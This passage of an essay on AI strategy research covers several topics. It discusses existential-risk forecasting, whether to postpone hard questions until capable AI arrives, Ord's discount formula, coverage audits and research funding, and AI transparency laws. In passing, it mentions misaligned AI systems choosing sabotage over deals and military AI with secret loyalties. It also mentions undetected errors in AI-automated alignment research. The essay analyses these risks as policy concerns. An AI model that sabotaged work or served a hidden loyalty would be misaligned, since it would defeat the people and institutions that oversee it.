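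Data on today's AI wouldn't settle how likely future AI is to cause human extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would reflect current systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about democracy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a better justification than a guess that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to academic forecasts of extinction, but think forecasts of AI milestones are more useful for policy. The tournament shows that milestone forecasts can be badly wrong too, although those errors were known within three years.

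Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones, such as calling a risk "negligible". Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites its question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd's estimate was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and jumped to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is one case, chosen with hindsight, and the forecast was made only weeks ahead, during a visible military build-up.

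Hickman thinks forecasting extreme risks is mainly useful for finding the events that should change our minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000. The error arguably supports her case for numbers, since nobody would have noticed it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" each time.

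Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting how much of an estimate is ignorance. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence for rolling a star covers one side in six, which Lohn calls Belief. The evidence against it covers two sides, so the Plausibility of a star, the highest probability still possible, is four in six. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that hides how much of the die is unknown. For an unprecedented event such as an AI-enabled coup, Belief might be close to zero and Plausibility close to one. That range would be honest but not much help in setting a budget.

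### The case against doing research at all

Even with good estimates of the danger, researchers would still need to find ways to prevent it. Dickens (2025) argues in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* that if transformative AI arrives within a decade, conventional research will not have solved problems such as gradual disempowerment, AI welfare and moral error by then. Philosophers have made little progress on some comparable problems in 300 years. Researchers can't tell how much progress they have made, and failing on even one problem could be catastrophic.

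Dickens names eight such problems. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being solved in time, independently of the others, the chance of solving all eight would be 0.4 per cent. He would prefer to pause developing the most advanced AI, though he doubts that a pause is achievable or would necessarily help. He also suggests studying which approaches would help with all the problems at once, or getting AI to work on them.

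One commenter, who was researching inequality and power concentration, also wanted a global pause. They had no idea how to help bring one about, but had at least some idea of how to reduce the concentration of power. Another commenter agreed with Dickens that the community had many researchers and too few people doing other things.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argued that most of these problems can be solved, apart from moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare. The commenter thought that preventing disempowerment would require campaigns as well as research. Another reply pointed out that several companies and governments could afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these problems, but none had done so. Past progress may therefore be a poor guide to what a large effort could achieve.

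Dickens gives a good reason not to rely on research alone, but he sets a very high standard by asking whether research will *solve* the problems. If research raised the chance of solving one of the eight problems from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of solving them all would rise by a fifth. Researchers can also help without solving a problem, by persuading people that it exists. Even Dickens credits Anthropic with working on AI welfare, though he calls the effort weak. In his own essay, he argues about a question with almost no data, and he hopes to change what researchers do.

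The objection is strongest for value choice, where people may never agree on what would count as a solution. It is weaker for power concentration. A legislature can require military AI systems to refuse illegal orders without a complete theory of power, as long as someone has noticed the danger and drafted a workable rule.

### Which conclusions survive without data?

Some conclusions depend much less on data than others. The two kinds differ mainly in whether anyone can find a mistake in them before the event in question happens.

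| Kind of conclusion | What could show it is wrong today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A conceptual point | A contradiction or counterexample | It may be correct but unimportant |
| A list of possibilities | Proof that an item is impossible, or an important omission | It doesn't show which items are likely |
| A conditional claim ("if A, then B") | A flaw in the reasoning, or a test on a smaller case | A may never happen |
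| A point forecast ("a 3 per cent chance by 2100") | Usually very little | Nobody can check it in time |

The "unilateralist's curse", which Sandberg includes among the institute's concepts, is a good conceptual point. Suppose ten laboratories each discover how to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish. We can see why the laboratories should consult one another first without any data on pathogens, although data would help show how often the situation arises.

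Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg made a similar contribution by studying claims that particle accelerators are safe. Suppose physicists calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. The example shows that the physicists should spend more effort checking their argument than refining their answer, though it doesn't establish how dangerous accelerators are.

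Limited data can also rule out part of the range of possible answers. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one in 10,000 chance of ending the species each year, it would have had only about a two in a billion chance of surviving that long. The natural risk is therefore probably much lower, though the calculation needs care because only a surviving species can make it. Institute researchers used fossil evidence to set an upper limit on this risk, which supports the view that people now pose a greater threat to humanity than nature does. The limit applies only to natural disasters and does not show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

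Lists and conditional claims can guide preparations even when the odds are unknown. Famine belonged on any list of global dangers in 1968, and planning for it would have been reasonable, but Ehrlich was wrong to predict it so confidently. A list of ways to seize power with AI can likewise help people design safeguards, even if nobody knows which way is most likely. The argument that AI could lock in values permanently is a chain of conditional claims, so people can use it to identify steps that a safeguard could block.

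Some decisions require at least a rough probability. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 per cent. A government would buy it if it accepted either the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent or the experts' 3 per cent, but not if it thought the chance was close to zero. If the safeguard cost 10 units, the threshold would be 2 per cent, and the government would buy it only if it accepted the experts' estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, and cheap safeguards are more likely to qualify than drastic ones.

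## Should the hardest questions wait for more capable AI?

Researchers can make some progress on questions with little data, but the work is slow and hard to check. If AI systems will soon do it faster and better, there is a case for leaving the hardest questions to them.

### The just-in-time case

In their February 2026 essay *Which questions can't we punt?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a Forethought researcher who posts as Lizka argue that AI strategy researchers should leave some questions for later. The field has more open questions than its researchers can study, and at some point AI tools and wider human interest will provide far more capacity for the work. Research that nobody needs before then may turn out to be almost worthless, because a much larger effort will soon overtake it. They conclude that researchers should mainly study whatever could improve decisions people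 will face before that capacity arrives, or could make it arrive earlier.

They define the early period as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches a hundred times its present level. At that rate, the field would do in a month or two what now takes eight to seventeen years. They roughly guess that this will happen in about five years, with a range of perhaps 18 months to 15 years.

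Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think an area's importance and past neglect are enough to justify working on it now. For issues that will arise late, they would assume a question can wait unless someone gives a specific reason why it can't. They judge each question separately instead of accepting or rejecting whole subjects.

| Area | Worth studying now | Could wait |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Nearer-term coups, and which checks and balances AI would weaken | Safeguards against coups that only very strong AI makes possible |
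| Law | Rules for weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| Space | Basic concepts, and a rough idea of what might happen | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |
| AI welfare | When AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse | Exactly how companies should respond to different claims that AI systems make about themselves |
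| Deals with AI systems | Whether systems able to make deals will arrive early | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned system to prefer a deal to sabotage |

They would also keep working on basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is and when to treat several systems as one. AI may learn to do strategy research with concepts people give it before it can invent good new ones. If so, better concepts would make its later work more useful. Other distant questions may need an early start because the thinking has to be done in sequence, so extra researchers can't speed it up much. They often recommend a quick first analysis even of questions they would postpone, in case they have misjudged the timing.

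### Timing and measurability

Whether a question can wait doesn't depend on how much data exists on it. Nobody has good data on which checks and balances would stop working if AI did much of a government's work, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want researchers to predict it anyway, because waiting to find out from experience would be too late. Some questions with excellent data could wait. If Anthropic keeps its logs, researchers could study in 2031 what people asked Claude in 2026, and the delay would do little harm unless a decision in the meantime depended on the answer.

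Postponement and streetlight bias can leave the same questions unstudied. A researcher who avoids space governance because it has no data can easily say that she is waiting for better AI. Her choice of what to study instead is better evidence of her reason. She is following the just-in-time advice if she moves to checks and balances, but probably not if she moves to usage statistics that won't affect any early decision.

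Streetlight bias can also come from neat theory rather than available data, as in Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about superintelligence. In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes pass over questions about early AI in favour of questions about later periods that seem to have higher stakes or are easier to formalise. They think the modelling of imperfect agents is one topic neglected in this way. It is easier to write equations for what two perfectly rational AI systems would agree to than for how a ministry would behave if half its officials relied on chatbots. Their suggestion is an impression, and they give no count of papers to support it. If they are right, the next decade gets too little attention because some researchers study the present, where there is data, and others study the distant future, where the theory is neater.

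### Ord's discount

Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, replied in the comments that the argument would succeed if we knew which topics will receive all this extra work in time. We don't, and he showed how much difference the uncertainty makes. Let *p* be the chance that later AI work makes today's research on a topic redundant. If redundant research is worth almost nothing, then

expected value of research now = (1 − *p*) × its value if no such help comes

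The expected value falls by half when *p* is 0.5 and by 90% when *p* is 0.9. Ord pointed out that a person's best project in one area is quite often more than twice as valuable as their best project in another, so halving the value of one may not change their choice. Suppose work on checks and balances can't wait, but a researcher would do three times as much good on space governance if AI never helped with either. She should still choose space governance unless *p* is above two-thirds.

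A whole field can divide its effort between topics. Ord assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the work on a topic brings the same benefit. The value of one more researcher is then inversely proportional to the number already at work, as in the usual formula for neglectedness. The field does best when an extra researcher would be equally valuable on every topic, so

researchers on a topic ∝ importance × (1 − *p*)

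A topic with a *p* of 0.5 should therefore get half as many researchers as an equally important topic that can't wait, and a topic with a *p* of 0.9 should get a tenth as many.

The table applies the formula to 40 researchers, on the invented assumption that space governance is three times as important as checks and balances.

| Chance that later AI work makes today's work on space governance redundant | Researchers on space governance | Researchers on checks and balances |
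|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 10 |
| 50% | 24 | 16 |
| 67% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 31 |
| 99% | 1 | 39 |

Even with a 90 per cent chance of help, almost a quarter of the researchers would stay with space governance, far more than a quick first analysis needs. So the just-in-time argument supports moving some researchers to other topics, but it supports abandoning a topic only when help is almost certain.

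Ord acknowledged that he had simplified by assuming that later help will be either overwhelming or negligible. With moderate help, today's research would keep part of its value. If the total work on a topic is equally likely to stay the same, triple or grow a hundredfold, today's research keeps about 45 per cent of its value on average:

(1 + 1/3 + 1/100) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.45

The two sides disagree most about how high *p* can reasonably be. On all but a few topics, Ord finds it hard to be more than 90 per cent sure that a great deal of AI analysis will happen before the issue becomes critical. Outsiders might not have access to the best tools. People might need the analysis earlier than expected, since new ideas take time to spread. AI might also become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy.

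Cotton-Barratt thinks a value of *p* above 90 per cent is often justified. If AI brings enormous progress in many areas, some useful things will become so easy that somebody will almost certainly do them long before the hardest projects are possible. But *p* also depends on when people need the answer. For a decision about five years away, the guess in the essay implies only a roughly even chance that the extra capacity will come first.

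### When the help doesn't come

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's mathematics but questioned using a simple discount. Work on a late question is useful mainly in futures where AI help fails to arrive in time, so a researcher should consider how much she could achieve in those futures. Using the formula means assuming that her work would be as useful there as anywhere else.

A study of space law might be worth 10 units in an ordinary future without AI help. With an even chance of help, the formula gives it an expected value of 5. But help might fail to arrive because one company makes rapid AI progress in secret, and then hardly anyone would read the study. If that cut its value to 2, its expected value would be 1. If help failed to arrive because AI progress was slow, people would have years to use the study, which might then be worth 15 units, for an expected value of 7.5.

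Cotton-Barratt expects futures without timely help from AI to go significantly worse, but he is unsure whether researchers have more influence over those futures. He adds that researchers might be able to make timely help more likely, which would benefit every postponed question. Ord agrees with that point and that picturing the futures without help is technically correct, but he doubts that doing so would change the simple analysis much. Someone already working on a late question can write as if no AI adviser will be available, but this method is harder to use for choosing between topics.

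### Uneven progress

Whether AI becomes good at philosophy as early as it becomes good at engineering matters most for questions without data. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous theorems. Mathematics suits them because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward it for correct solutions, a method called reinforcement learning. Ord has said that this training improves only abilities where success can be verified and that companies care enough about to train. He thinks test scores have therefore become a worse guide to how good models are at everything else.

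In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of alignment research by how people judge the results. The distinction also applies to strategy research, as the examples in the last column show.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | An example from AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A score improves | Making a model more accurate at sorting policy documents |
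| Normal science, including mathematics | A hypothesis fits the data, or a proof is valid | Finding out whether a data release changed what researchers study |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Deciding who should choose the values of advanced AI |

Carlsmith puts philosophy, futurism and some political debate in the conceptual group, and thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress in these areas. Most macrostrategy belongs there too. In his replies to readers, he granted that research to make AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than research to align it. If strategy research is also harder to automate, powerful systems could arrive before good advice on what to do with them.

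AI might also produce plenty of conceptual research that looks good but isn't. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research on "fuzzy tasks" will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the AI is not trying to sabotage the work. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. People could also combine correct findings into an overconfident conclusion. The paper is about whether AI systems are safe to release, but strategy also contains many fuzzy tasks.

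A hundredfold increase in research does little to correct a systematic error. For example, 100 AI-written estimates of the chance of a coup might each have a random error of typically 10 percentage points, and all might also be 5 points too low because the models share a mistaken assumption. Averaging them would reduce the random error to about 1 point but leave the shared error at 5. A reader might mistake the precision of that average for accuracy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see a similar danger and want early systems to help with research instead of "burying us in convincing-seeming slop".

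### Philosophy and forecasting

There is little systematic evidence of how well AI does conceptual work. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. William MacAskill and the podcast host Rob Wiblin have discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. These are users' impressions rather than test results. They are compatible, because a model can be very good at finding gaps in a philosopher's argument without being able to identify the right conclusion.

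In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of philosophy eventually without special effort, but he is more worried about whether developers can get capable systems to do it well. He thinks this could be especially difficult in ethics, where good work may be harder to recognise than in other conceptual research, or may depend on what is distinctive about human beings. "Eventually" is also a weak assurance for anyone deciding which questions to postpone, because they need AI's help before they have to make the decisions that depend on the answers.

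Researchers can run large tests of AI forecasting, but only over short periods. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 questions about real events and resolved them several months later. Such a system makes it much easier to measure how well AI forecasts a few months ahead, but researchers would still have to wait 25 years for the result of a 25-year forecast. They could instead train a model only on text written before 1997 and give it the questions about nuclear proliferation and borders that people answered that year. That would be a real test of forecasting over decades, but the model would have far less to learn from than today's models do.

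Forecasters can also go wrong by choosing a question because it will have a clear answer. Ord defended his rather vague definition of transformative AI on these grounds, because he wanted to know how long people have to make AI safe. A more checkable question is when AI could replace 99 per cent of today's fully remote jobs, but the answer might depend on the last 1 per cent. The law might reserve some of those jobs for humans, for instance, which has little to do with how dangerous AI is.

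### Plans for questions nobody can check

Carlsmith proposes to automate the checkable parts of alignment research first. Developers could then set large numbers of automated researchers to work on better ways of judging the rest, such as studying how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks that people judge well to tasks that they judge badly, or testing whether AI assistants help people spot mistakes in work they couldn't otherwise assess. Carlsmith suspects that such help has limits. He finds it hard to imagine ordinary online workers using it to evaluate new research in string theory.

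Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan based on the idea that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to improve them. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan fails if any step fails, so if each generation has a 95 per cent chance of recognising better work than its own, the chance of getting through ten generations without a failure is about 60 per cent. Skilled reasoning might also leave the choice of values unresolved. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree.

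A third plan, from Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuition and others on simple theories. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, then ask the system that did best about the rest. The weakness is that the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a rough human comparison, forecasters' short-range accuracy was only weakly related to their estimates of existential risk, so picking the most accurate forecasters would have done little to settle which estimate to believe. Superintelligent systems might differ from people in this respect, but developers couldn't establish that by testing them only on questions with checkable answers.

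Despite these doubts, Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60 per cent odds that the world could *in principle* build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if AI fell short, it would probably get closer than people do. But these odds aren't tied to any date, so they are not an estimate of Ord's *p*, which requires the help to come in time.

### Which questions are safest to postpone?

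If AI helps most where it can check its answers, then *p* is higher for measurable questions than for others. Consider two equally important questions that people need to answer in ten years. One depends on usage data, and there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will have dealt with it by then. The other is who should decide the values of advanced AI, and the chance is only 30 per cent. Ord's formula would put seven times as many people on the second question today, because the chance that AI will not have dealt with it is 70 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the first. Uneven progress would then be a reason for people to leave measurable questions to AI, whereas streetlight bias draws them towards those questions.

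However, whatever makes a question hard for AI may also make it hard for people. If a year of human work brings only a seventh as much progress on the question about values, the advantage disappears. So the argument is strongest for uncheckable questions that people can still make progress on, such as how to keep military AI under lawful control. These questions also come up early, which is a reason to work on them under either argument.

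Good answers from AI might also change nothing for a while. Lizka lists five reasons why automation can be slow in any field, of which only the first is about ability: AI may perform poorly, or people may distrust it, prefer a human touch, take time to adopt it, or protect human jobs on purpose. A parliament might want human experts to vouch for an AI system's advice on limiting the government's power, and there will be few such experts if everyone has postponed the subject. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn against assuming that people will quickly defer to AI advice, and they think building coalitions around some late issues may be worthwhile now.

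80,000 Hours agrees that macrostrategy may become easier with better information and tools, but thinks it unwise to rely on automating it soon, because AI's abilities develop so unevenly. Wei Dai is more pessimistic. He thinks that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, at least one risk, such as concentrated power or the mistreatment of AI systems, will probably remain unacceptably high. Protecting AI welfare, for example, may require a good understanding of consciousness. If he is right, researchers can't rely on more capable AI to answer the questions they postpone, and should consider how to gain more time before it arrives.

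## How can researchers and funders guard against the bias?

If researchers can't count on AI to answer the hardest questions in time, they have to decide how much effort to give those questions now. Data can distort that decision when a researcher picks a topic because she has a dataset, when funders don't notice what nobody is studying, or when grants reward the safest projects. Each problem needs its own safeguard, and there is little evidence that most of these safeguards work.

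### Start from a decision

The bias starts when a researcher opens a dataset and asks what she could do with it. She can avoid this by starting from a decision somebody has to make, listing what would change it, and only then looking for data. Holden Karnofsky used this approach in 2022 to list questions about advanced AI. For each question, he explained what people could do differently with a good answer, suggested how to begin, and estimated how many people were already working on it, often fewer than ten.

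Suppose a defence ministry is about to buy an AI system that will pass on orders and allocate supplies. Parliament can attach a condition to the contract, that the system must refuse unlawful orders. The condition could fail in several ways:

- Somebody in the ministry could retrain the system to stop refusing.
- The system could misjudge which orders are unlawful.
- Officials could send unlawful orders through a different system.

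The researcher can decide which of these is worth studying by asking what Parliament would do with the answer. Suppose abuse of the system would cause a loss of 200 units and has a 2 per cent chance of happening, for an expected loss of 4. The condition would itself impose a loss of 1.2 units. It would halve the chance of abuse, saving 2, but only if nobody can secretly remove the refusals. If Parliament thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone can, the expected saving is 1, and it will reject the condition. If researchers could find out before the vote whether secret removal is possible, Parliament would adopt the condition half the time and gain 0.8 when it did, so the answer is worth 0.4 units on average. A survey of how often the ministry's staff use chatbots would be easier, but it is worth nothing to this decision if Parliament would vote the same way whatever the survey found.

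The researcher would then ask who in the ministry could remove the refusals without anyone else noticing, and what would stop them. To find out, the researcher could read draft contracts, interview officials and ask engineers to try removing the refusals on a test system. Many questions about AI and power are much broader. For example, Fazl Barez explored which AI capabilities are likely to empower states and which could empower citizens, at a workshop covered in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. That question is important, but Parliament couldn't act on the answer until somebody had connected it to a choice like this one.

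The case for this method rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, and the argument is similar to Deaton's complaint about economists who let a convenient event determine their question. A researcher who uses the method may spend weeks on a question and then find no way to answer it. The method also favours decisions with a date and a known decision-maker, and no single decision sets the long-run trajectory. For subjects like that, she has to look for smaller decisions that contribute to the outcome, such as who may amend a company's rules for how its AI behaves.

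### Compare coverage with importance

Even researchers who choose their questions carefully can collectively neglect some, because nobody sees the whole field. A regular coverage audit would show where the work is going. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* shows that this is feasible for policy documents, using a snapshot of the AGORA collection from 23 March 2026. It publishes its results in seven online dashboards and accepts corrections from anyone. An audit of strategy research would need a list of papers and grants instead of laws, and categories for value choice and the long-run trajectory, which earlier counts left out.

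The auditors would then compare each topic's share of the work with a ranking of importance by people who don't depend on the field for grants. In this invented example, a panel has divided 100 points among five topics:

| Topic | Papers | Share of papers | Importance points | Points ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI usage and jobs | 90 | 45% | 25 | 0.6 |
| Compute and chips | 60 | 30% | 20 | 0.7 |
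| Long-run trajectory | 20 | 10% | 15 | 1.5 |
| Power concentration | 20 | 10% | 25 | 2.5 |
| Who chooses AI's values | 10 | 5% | 15 | 3.0 |

The choice of AI's values has the largest gap, but this doesn't yet show that more people should study it. The auditors should publish any reason for the gap beside the figure. For example, nobody may know how to make progress on the topic, another field may already cover it, or later AI may be likely to do the work in time, a chance Ord's formula takes into account. A large gap that nobody can explain would be better evidence of bias than the ratio alone.

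Most of the effort goes into checking the classification. If a language model classifies 60 of 1,000 papers as covering a rare topic, two people could read all 60 and remove the mistakes. Finding the papers it missed is harder. If they read 100 of the other 940 and found none on the topic, the model could still have missed as many as 28. Publishing an audit's results will achieve little unless some funders agree in advance to respond to them.

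### Pay people to explore

A researcher may know that her field is neglecting a question and still have good reason to avoid it. As in the model by Hoelzemann and colleagues, she would bear the whole loss if she failed, while everyone would share what she learned. Even finding that a project is worthless would save others from trying it. Funders can change her incentives with money, but not by telling her about the gap.

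In the earlier example with five agents, where everyone knows of a project worth 6, an agent who explored would lose 0.6 on average. A payment slightly larger than that would persuade one agent to explore and raise the group's expected earnings from 60 to about 67. Paying four agents about 1.5 each, or 6 in total, would get all four unknown projects explored and raise them to about 77. The payments have to be larger because an agent gains less from exploring when three others might make the discovery for her. The funder must also make sure the four choose different projects.

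For questions where success is hard to recognise, paying for the attempt is cheaper than offering a prize for success. In theory, a prize could work equally well. A prize of just over 3 for finding a project worth 15 would persuade the first agent, since she has a one in five chance of winning it. But if people recognise only 30 per cent of high-value projects, the prize would have to be over 31, because she would be less likely to win it and less likely to benefit from her own discovery.

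A funder could reserve a fixed share of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for questions without datasets. Reviewers would then compare hard proposals with one another instead of with safer ones. Multi-year salaries would help too, because in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, fixed pay works better when nobody can measure the output. A funder could also limit the number of teams it supports on any one measurable question, which would imitate the competition that reduced the streetlight effect in the laboratory.

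Funders should also pay researchers to report failures. Suppose there are five ways to approach a question and only one works. If four researchers each pick a way at random, without hearing about the others' failures, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. If each one reads about the earlier failures and tries a new way, the chance is 80 per cent. A useful report would explain what the researcher tried, why she stopped and what would make the approach worth trying again.

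The laboratory game is good evidence that incentives affect exploration, but it did not test a reserved fund. Most of the projects such a fund supports will probably fail.

### Use methods that suit thin data

Researchers may also avoid a question because they don't know how to study it without a dataset. They could begin with historical cases, provided these include failures. A researcher who studied only successful coups might notice that nine out of ten plotters seized a broadcaster. If nine out of ten failed plotters did too, seizing one doesn't explain who succeeds. Structured expert judgement, like the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, can show where experts agree and why they differ, but it can't correct an error they all share.

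Scenarios and simulation games help researchers find out what decision-makers would need to know. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies competing to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said attempts to design a shorter version had failed. The game's facilitators looked back on 43 games over four years and concluded that races between developers are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. An independent party collected their views in a structured way, but they were judging a game they had run themselves.

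*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three games for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

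In the game, the officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They concluded that governments need to be able to evaluate AI themselves and to agree on thresholds for a crisis in advance. The exercise showed how these gaps would hamper a real response, though an official could have thought of both needs without it.

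Shamir and colleagues describe what the officials discussed and which priorities they identified, but this doesn't show whether any government later acted differently. The designers also based the scenario on the second *International AI Safety Report*, which has chapters on cyberattacks but none on concentrated power. A game can therefore repeat the gaps in the research it is based on. Researchers could use the same format to study concentrated power by having the cabinet members learn, for instance, that a military AI system was secretly loyal to one of them.

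Climate researchers have tested a simulation more thoroughly. UMass Lowell (2026) describes a study in which they ran 37 sessions for 949 decision-makers using En-ROADS, a computer model for trying out climate policies, and surveyed them before and after. Participants became better at telling effective policies from popular but weak ones, and many planned to act. But only about 32 per cent completed both surveys, and they may have been the most enthusiastic. If, for example, they improved by 10 points and everyone else learned nothing, the average improvement would be about 3 points.

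Games about AI should at least include surveys like these, but researchers would learn less from the results. En-ROADS uses a model that its developers have tested against historical data, so researchers can check whether players' beliefs became more accurate. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI-enabled coup, so a survey could show that players had changed their minds, but not that they were now right. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations in its "Day After" series on advanced AI. These have a more modest aim, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness".

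### Fifteen ways to create missing evidence

Some questions lack data only because companies and governments keep it private, and laws could change that. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose 15 policy aims that would produce evidence without restricting what AI systems may do. They scored Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US on each aim in February 2025, counting only measures already in place.

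| Aim | Fully met | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a government institute to study AI risks | 5 | 0 |
| Register advanced models, even unreleased ones | 3 | 0 |
| Document each model's intended behaviour and basic facts | 1 | 2 |
| Require developers to assess risks | 2 | 1 |
| Require independent risk assessments | 0 | 3 |
| Require plans to reduce risks to society | 1 | 2 |
| Report on a model's uses and effects after release | 1 | 0 |
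| Document security measures | 1 | 1 |
| Document computing power and where it is | 0 | 1 |
| Document how to shut systems down | 0 | 1 |
| Give regulators these documents, and the public an edited version | 0 | 3 |
| Let courts compare a developer's documents with its peers' | 0 | 0 |
| Label AI-generated content | 1 | 2 |
| Protect whistleblowers | 2 | 0 |
| Report serious incidents | 1 | 0 |

The EU had met 14 of the aims at least in part, while Canada, the UK and the US had each met only the first. Brazil had proposed several measures but had not enacted them.

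Most of the aims concern documents, because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid recording dangers. Lawyers often warn them that an engineer's email about a hazard could help the other side win a lawsuit. If the law requires a record and lets outsiders examine it, a company has more reason to manage the risk well and show that it did.

Casper and colleagues discuss two objections. One is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that paperwork is far less burdensome than limits on products, and that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. The other is that the information could lead to stricter laws. They answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. Both replies are reasonable, but they understate the need for skilled government staff to read the documents. Without such staff,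 governments will collect the documents without learning from them.

### What has changed since the scorecard

The largest change has come from American states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. California's law took effect in January 2026 and the other two start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that the three laws also prepare the way for independent audits. According to the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Policy Tracker*, 21 countries and the European Commission have called for compulsory testing of advanced models by outside experts before launch.

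Disclosure rules can leave out a lot, as New York's law does. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so strategy researchers may never see them. Reportable incidents include a loss of control or a theft of a model that causes death or injury, so a company that discovered a secret loyalty in its model before anyone was hurt might not have to report it. The EU's rules have gaps too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that reading the Act's definition of a serious incident too literally could defeat the purpose of reporting.

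Whistleblowers could reveal what official reports omit, but they take large risks. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch also point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, whereas many of the dangers that AI employees fear are not yet illegal. In the US, federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal in August 2026. California has some protection, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The scorecard lists the EU as protecting whistleblowers, but the law firm Cleary Gottlieb says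 in its briefing *Whistleblowing in Focus* that protection for reporting violations of the AI Act would begin only on 2 August 2026.

These measures would help most with research on power concentration. A register of unreleased models could show whether a company's private systems were far ahead of its public ones, and an insider might expose a hidden loyalty. Meeting the 15 aims would not show which values AI ought to follow and would reveal little about the long-run trajectory.

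### Make obscure problems clear

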